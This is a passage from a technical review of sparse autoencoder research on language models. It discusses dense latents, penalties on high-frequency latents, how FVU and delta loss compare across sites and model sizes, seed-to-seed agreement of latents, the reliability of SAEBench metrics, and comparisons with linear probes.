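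Dense latents are few, but they make up a noticeable part of L0. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B that imply roughly 100 dense latents in a dictionary of 16,384. Each fires on more than 10% of tokens, so together they add at least ten active latents per token on average.

To test whether dense latents come from the training method or from the activations, they trained a TopK SAE on that layer, removed the space spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. Training for longer did not reduce the number of dense latents.

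This is good evidence that something in the activations produces dense latents. It does not show that each dense latent represents a single feature, because a direction that mixes many sparse features could also be active on most tokens. Sun and colleagues accept that some dense latents may be mixtures of this kind.

Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE's latents cannot have negative values, so a quantity that can be positive or negative needs two of them. If the quantity is +3, the latent along d has the value 3. If it is −3, the latent along −d does. Sun and colleagues measured this with the score

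sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ),

which is 1 for an exactly opposite pair. Two identical latents would also score 1, but they found no such duplicates. Most latents that fired on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and for both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B.

### What dense latents represent

Some latents track quantities that are relevant at every token, so we would expect them to be dense. Sun and colleagues found latents in Gemma 2 2B that track the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. A model needs this information to predict where a sentence will end. At the last layer, 21 dense latents each raise or lower the probability of many tokens that begin with the same letter. One fires on 16% of tokens, and 99 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with T.

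Other dense latents at the last layer seem to control how confident the model is. They lie partly in directions that hardly affect token scores directly. These directions still affect confidence because the model divides the residual stream by its length before calculating the scores. Suppose the component in such a direction has size 4 and the rest of the vector has length 3. The total length is then 5 instead of 3, so every score shrinks by 40% and the prediction becomes less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed the variation along one such direction, the model's predictions became more confident. The effect was much smaller when they kept the normalisation factor fixed, which suggests that the direction acts mainly through normalisation. Some similar latents had almost no effect on confidence, however.

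The most unusual group, found in the middle layers, stays active over long stretches of text, and the meaning of these latents seems to change from one text to the next. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and asked a language model to judge which of the two topics the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs with the best results, the judge was unsure in 2% to 5% of cases when given examples from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. This fits the idea that the latents mark the current topic, but these were the best cases, and the latents could also stand for something very general.

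Another group of dense latents separates content words, such as nouns and verbs, from function words, and a pair aligns with PC1. All these categories together cover less than half of the dense latents. Nearly all of this analysis used JumpReLU SAEs on one two-billion-parameter model, so it is uncertain whether larger models have more dense latents or different ones.

### Penalising frequency

*Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith, 2025), one of several informal research notes published together by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, proposed changing the sparsity penalty to target latents that fire often. McDougall and colleagues adapted this for Gemma 3 by keeping their L0 penalty and adding a second penalty for high-frequency latents.

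Such a penalty has to grow faster than the frequency. If it is proportional to the square of each latent's frequency, one latent that fires on half of all tokens adds 0.5² = 0.25, while 50 latents that each fire on 1% add only 50 × 0.01² = 0.005 in total. This penalty is easy to train with JumpReLU, because the method that estimates gradients for L0 also works for the frequency of a single latent within a batch.

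When McDougall and colleagues used an aggressive version of the penalty, no latent in their residual stream SAEs fired on more than 10% of tokens. They measured this on 50,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, across model sizes and depths.

The main argument for the penalty is that frequent latents get lower interpretability scores. McDougall and colleagues found only a slight difference on Gemma 3 1B, but they measured it after the penalty had removed the most frequent latents. The scores are also a poor test of whether frequent latents mean anything. Each latent gets a single description, so a latent that marks the current topic would score badly even if it worked perfectly.

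A reader of the DeepMind note objected that frequent latents might be axes of a space that the model uses densely. If so, splitting them into rarer latents could move the SAE further from the model's features while improving the SAE's interpretability scores.

### What removing dense latents could lose

Suppose Sun and colleagues are right that position in the sentence is a real dense signal. Two opposite latents could cover it on every token, but if the penalty works as intended and no latent fires on more than 10% of tokens, covering it takes at least ten. L0 need not change, since only one of the ten has to be active at a time, and each may even be easier to describe, for example as "early in a sentence about sport". But no single latent would then represent position throughout the text, so a researcher tracing how the model uses position would find ten partial explanations, and removing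 one latent would erase the signal from at most a tenth of the tokens.

The SAE might also leave out part of the signal. If the missing part lies along the directions that control confidence, the model's predictions could become overconfident when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. McDougall and colleagues do not compare SAEs trained with and without the penalty, so the size of either loss is unknown. An estimate would require measuring the reconstruction error within the space of the removed dense latents and testing how well a few latents still predict position.

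If a dense latent is a mixture of sparse features, splitting it is an improvement. But the penalty depends only on how often the latent fires, not on whether it is such a mixture.

A better solution may be to handle dense signals separately. The abstract of the workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs trained from different random seeds find the same dense space but different latents within it. The space therefore seems more reliable than any single dense latent. An SAE could pass the activation's coordinates in that space directly to the output and use sparse latents for the rest, as Delisle and Tan do for PC1. Sun and colleagues also suggest designs that reserve capacity for dense spaces. The dense part would still need to be interpreted separately, but it would no longer take up latents meant for sparse features.

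## Comparing autoencoders across sites, model sizes and training runs

Researchers mostly compare SAEs by FVU, delta loss and L0. These metrics work reasonably well for two SAEs at the same site of the same model. They are harder to interpret when the site or model changes, and they do not measure whether a second training run would find the same latents.

### Why delta loss depends on the site

Lieberum and colleagues found roughly the same FVU at all three sites in Gemma 2, but a consistently higher delta loss for residual stream SAEs than for attention and MLP SAEs. McDougall and colleagues report the same pattern for Gemma 3. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the delta loss is higher because later layers receive everything from earlier layers through the residual stream, while a single sublayer usually contributes only a small part of it. Replacing the whole stream with its mean also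 does far more damage than doing the same to one sublayer's output.

Suppose a sublayer's output has 1% of the variance of the residual stream. An SAE with an FVU of 0.2 on that output leaves an error of 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 of the stream's variance. An SAE with the same FVU on the residual stream leaves an error of 0.2, a hundred times as large. It would need an FVU of 0.002 to match the sublayer SAE's error.

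However, the residual stream SAE replaces much more of the model's computation. After 13 blocks, the stream contains 26 sublayer outputs. If SAEs replaced all of them, each with an error of 0.002, the errors would add up to 0.052, assuming they are unrelated and later sublayers neither magnify nor cancel them. That total is a quarter of the residual stream SAE's error, while the error from one sublayer is a hundredth of it. A low delta loss at one MLP output is therefore weak evidence that MLP SAEs would describe a whole model better.

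He et al. came to a different conclusion for Llama-3.1-8B, reporting that residual stream SAEs generally did best on L0, explained variance and delta loss. They attribute this to cross-layer superposition, in which several sublayers each contribute part of a feature, so an SAE trained on one sublayer may not distinguish that sublayer's small part from noise.

The two explanations are compatible, because one concerns the size of the error and the other how much damage an error of a given size does. The findings are harder to reconcile. The attention SAEs from He and colleagues take the output after the projection as input, and many latents die there, which could explain poor attention results in Llama. It does not explain why MLP outputs would have a higher delta loss than the residual stream, since an error in one MLP output should still be small compared with the stream. A good first step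 would be to measure how much each sublayer contributes to the stream's variance in both models.

Delta loss also rises with depth at a single site, as it did in GPT-2 Small. For He and colleagues' residual stream SAEs, it rose from about 0.09–0.21 at layer 7 to 0.30–0.54 at layer 23, even though explained variance also rose, from roughly 64–71% to 68–76%.

### Definitions that can change the ranking

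Because He and colleagues' explained variance does not subtract the mean activation, it can favour one site over another. If V is the variance and M is the squared length of the mean, their unexplained share is

FVU × V / (V + M).

Two SAEs, one trained on the residual stream and one on an MLP output, might both have an FVU of 0.3. If M equals V at the residual stream, the unexplained share there is 0.15. If M is only a tenth of V at the MLP output, the share there is 0.27. The residual stream SAE then looks much better, although the two are equally good by the usual definition. This could contribute to the residual stream's apparent advantage in explained variance, but not to its advantage in delta loss. However, massive activations can make FVU itself look far too good.

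The result also depends on how one averages over tokens. Suppose one activation has a squared length of 100 and a squared error of 10, while another has a squared length of 1 and a squared error of 0.5. Dividing the total error by the total squared length gives 10.4%, but averaging the two tokens' own ratios gives 30%. He and colleagues state their formula for a single activation, so they could have used either method.

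"Loss recovered" depends on what replaces the activation in the baseline. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) uses zeros, while other papers use the mean activation. The table gives an invented example in which the model's normal loss is 2.50.

| Site | Loss with SAE | Loss with zeros | Loss with mean | Delta loss | Recovered, against zeros | Recovered, against mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
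| Residual stream | 2.60 | 12.50 | 7.50 | 0.10 | 99% | 98% |
| MLP output | 2.52 | 2.60 | 2.55 | 0.02 | 80% | 60% |

The residual stream SAE has five times the delta loss of the MLP SAE but recovers a larger share of the loss. Both measures are valid. Delta loss is how much the model's loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, and loss recovered compares that rise with the rise from ablating the site.

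Comparing SAEs with different L0s can mislead even at a single site. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained several SAE designs at layer 7 of GPT-2. A JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 93 explained 90.2% of the variance, and a TopK SAE with an L0 of 64 explained 89.2%. TopK also reached 90.2% with an L0 of 80, so JumpReLU's higher score in the first comparison doesn't show that it is the better design. Across sites, the same L0 may be stricter for the residual stream than for a sublayer's output, because the residual stream probably holds more features at a time than one sublayer adds.

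The same delta loss can represent very different amounts of lost capability in models of different sizes. Suppose prediction loss is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05. A delta loss of 0.1 then makes a small model with a loss of 3.5 about as good as one trained with 57% of the compute, and a larger model with a loss of 2.0 about as good as one trained with 38%. This is a reason to report compute equivalents, as Gao and colleagues did for GPT-4, alongside delta loss.

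### Latents that change with the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximise average cosine similarity, once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

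Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Even with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight SAEs.

Some of the latents that did not recur were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A researcher with only one SAE can therefore miss an interpretable latent by chance.

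The 30% figure is weaker evidence about the effect of model size than it seems, because the Llama SAE was also four times as wide as the Pythia one. On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as the dictionary gets wider. Delisle and Tan measured 66% agreement on the very similar Llama-3.1-8B with only 16,384 latents. They studied the residual stream instead of an MLP and compared only decoder directions, so the two results are not directly comparable, but width is a plausible reason for much of the gap. Agreement did not clearly decline with size across the ten models they tested.

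Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each latent recurs. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and, for each latent, counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. The table shows their results for TopK SAEs on three models.

| Model | Layer | Stable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents |
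|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 33.9% | 21.9% | 38.7% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 44.7% | 8.0% | 43.2% | 5.1% |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 48.4% | 3.1% | 43.3% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 42.1% | 13.6% | 63.4% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 7 | 51.3% | 6.2% | 31.6% | 46.8% |
| Pythia-160M | 10 | 46.1% | 6.4% | 45.6% | 11.4% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7 | 65.3% | 4.2% | 58.8% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 12 | 56.3% | 1.3% | 48.2% | 2.4% |
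| Gemma-2 2B | 18 | 68.1% | 0.5% | 50.9% | 2.0% |

Gemma, the largest model, mostly has the most reproducible latents. At equal width its expansion factor is only a third of the others', but this does not explain the whole difference. Gemma with 65,536 latents has a higher expansion factor than the small models with 16,384 latents (28 compared with 21), and it still has fewer unstable latents. Increasing the width has no consistent effect here. It makes the early GPT-2 SAE more reproducible and one of the Pythia SAEs much less so.

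Shared starting weights can make SAEs look more alike than they are. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope had started from the same random seed. If latents at neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 match, the shared seed may be part of the reason.

### How the sparsity rule affects agreement

Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between SAEs with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2, using 16,384 latents throughout.

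| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

For TopK at L0 = 64, the share of stable latents is 52.2% in this table but 44.7% in the previous one, although the settings appear to be the same. Differences of a few points between rows therefore mean little. Larger differences are more convincing, such as JumpReLU having about a third as many unstable latents as TopK at the same explained variance of 90.2%.

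Both studies also found that a higher k lowers agreement between TopK SAEs. This conflicts with the advice to raise L0 so that latents do not mix features that occur together, but agreement does not show that the latents are correct. If a low L0 or an L1 penalty favours a mixed direction, every run may learn the same mixture. In the earlier toy model, SAEs that all learned the same shape–colour pairs would have agreed despite being wrong.

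Longer training reduces instability only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### Why a subspace can recur when its latents do not

Suppose many features lie in one plane. An SAE can cover the plane with three latents 120 degrees apart, because any vector in the plane is a sum of non-negative amounts of two of them. One run may learn latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300. The closest pairs across the two runs have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so by the usual threshold none of the latents recurs, even though both sets cover the same plane.

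Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a plane. SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents' decoder directions also used fewer dimensions, with an effective rank of about 59% to 65% of the width, compared with 80% for stable ones. The strongest directions among one run's unstable latents described another run's unstable latents almost as well as that run's own strongest directions did. Some overlap is unavoidable, because 59% of GPT-2's width is still about 450 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would contain about 59% of a random vector's squared length. The unstable latents do come from a recognisable region, but it is far larger than the plane in the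 example.

Unstable latents seem to matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of latents, taking four times as many unstable ones as stable ones because unstable latents fire so rarely. Removing the stable latents still harmed reconstruction and prediction much more. Descriptions of unstable latents contained the word "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones, which suggests that many unstable latents detect fragments of words.

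This need not contradict Delisle and Tan's finding that the most important latents in GPT-2 recur least. Those latents make up only about 1% of the dictionary, so a random sample of unstable latents would contain few of them. Stability clearly distinguishes SAEs on trained GPT-2 from SAEs on a randomly initialised copy, and does so better than interpretability scores.

### Two attempts to make runs agree

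Brzozowski and Chung's remedy constrains the encoder. In an ordinary SAE, a latent's encoder direction e and decoder direction d can drift apart, even to the point of being perpendicular. They require e · d = 1 for every latent by training a free vector a and computing

e = a + ((1 − a · d) / ‖d‖²) d.

If d = (1, 0) and a = (0.3, 0.5), then e = (1, 0.5), and the dot product d · e is 1, as it is for any a. The constraint adds no loss term or setting to tune.

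With 65,536 latents and k = 20 on Gemma 2 2B, constrained SAEs agreed more closely across seeds than ordinary ones throughout training. They also had almost no dead latents, which may partly explain the higher agreement. The agreement measure averages over the latents in a dictionary, and dead latents are unlikely to match across seeds, so having fewer of them could raise the average by itself. Brzozowski and Chung also trained most of their SAEs on only 50 million tokens. Since longer training improves agreement anyway, the advantage could shrink in a full-length run.

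The constraint does not determine which set of latents should cover a plane. Rotating e and d together leaves e · d unchanged, so both sets in the example above satisfy the constraint equally well.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and trained the resulting SAE briefly on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. The method requires training several SAEs first, which is rarely practical for large projects.

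### Do better scores mean more useful latents?

Good reconstruction and reproducible latents are only indirect evidence that an SAE is useful. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues released SAEBench in 2025 to try to measure usefulness more directly. Delisle and Tan cite its result that SAEs with a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably do better on its other tests.

Chanin recommends abandoning the two SAEBench metrics that could get worse as an SAE trained:

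- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most relevant to one class, such as a profession, and checks that a classifier for that class suffers more than classifiers for other classes.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession, and checks whether removing latents corrects it.

The decline occurred for both metrics with 500 latents removed, and for SCR in two of four SAEs at the usual setting of 10 latents. On synthetic data with known features, SCR was negatively correlated with SAE quality when many latents were removed. TPP with 50 latents is mostly noise, since its average score was 0.094 and two single scores must differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable.

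The remaining metrics can separate very different SAEs but often fail to separate similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 metrics clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best with each seed. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones, so the choice of metric can decide which SAE looks best.

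A newer version of the probing test uses 113 datasets instead of 5, which lowers the smallest difference it can reliably detect with one-latent probes from 0.035 to 0.004. Chanin found this version the most reliable of the metrics.

These thresholds come from one SAE on Gemma-2-2B, but they can serve as a rough check on other claims. Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled SAE raised one-latent probe accuracy from 0.656 to 0.673, which is within the noise of the older test. Its interpretability score rose by 0.032, from 0.818 to 0.850, which is twice the smallest reliable difference of 0.016. The small declines in its SCR and TPP scores are weak evidence either way.

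### Comparisons with simple probes

The obvious alternative to an SAE for detecting a known concept is a linear probe, a classifier trained directly on the model's activations with labelled examples. In 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues compared such probes with classifiers trained on SAE latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that part of the SAEs' apparent advantage disappeared when the ordinary probes could also combine information from all tokens in a text. In earlier results favouring SAEs, the baseline probes had used only the last token's activation.

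Google DeepMind's team published its own negative results in March 2025, finding that probes on SAE latents generalised worse to unfamiliar data than probes on the original activations. The team writes in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", though it released a much larger suite in the same announcement. McDougall and colleagues say they are less excited about new SAE architectures but still interested in tracing circuits and debugging strange behaviour.

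One response has been to improve the training. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, replaced 30% of the tokens with "..." before running the language model. They hoped to break up accidental combinations of features, which encourage absorption. On eight datasets that differed from the probes' training data, this raised probe performance by 1.5% on Pythia-160M and 2.4% on Gemma-2-2B. Probes on the original activations still did better on both models.

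The test was hard for SAEs because they had an L0 of 20 and only 4,096 latents, which is an expansion factor of 1.8 on Gemma-2-2B. A wider SAE with a higher L0 might come closer, but masking alone was not enough at this setting.

Another response is that probes and SAEs do different jobs. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite Peng and colleagues (2025) for the view that SAE latents can support exploratory discovery. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for, whereas an SAE can suggest concepts that nobody thought to label. An SAE can also be expected to do worse than a probe when the concept is known, because its latents leave out part of the activation and the probe can use all of it.

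Saying that SAEs are for discovery is a fair reply to the probing results, but it changes what counts as success. Supporters now need cases in which latents led to something new that held up in a test without the SAE. A list of readable latents or a small gain on a benchmark of known concepts doesn't meet this standard. Kissane and colleagues' work on attention heads in GPT-2 Small comes close.

### Which models and sites the tests cover

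Most of this evidence comes from the residual stream of models with at most two billion parameters.

| Study | Question | Largest model | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | agreement between seeds | Llama 3 8B | MLP, and residual stream on smaller models |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | agreement between seeds | Gemma-2 2B | residual stream |
| Delisle and Tan | agreement between seeds | Llama-3.1-70B | residual stream |
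| Brzozowski and Chung | constrained training | Gemma 2 2B | residual stream |
| Chanin | reliability of benchmarks | mainly Gemma-2-2B | residual stream |
| Narayanaswamy and colleagues | masking and probes | Gemma-2-2B | residual stream |

Paulo and Belrose found no consistent difference between sites across models. MLP latents agreed more than residual stream latents in GPT-2 and in the small model SmolLM, but not in Pythia. None of the six studies reports agreement for attention outputs. If Gerasimov and colleagues are right that features sharing a low-dimensional space are hard to identify individually, attention SAEs should agree less across seeds than MLP SAEs of the same width and L0. Training SAEs with a few seeds at each site in GPT-2 Small would be enough for a first test.
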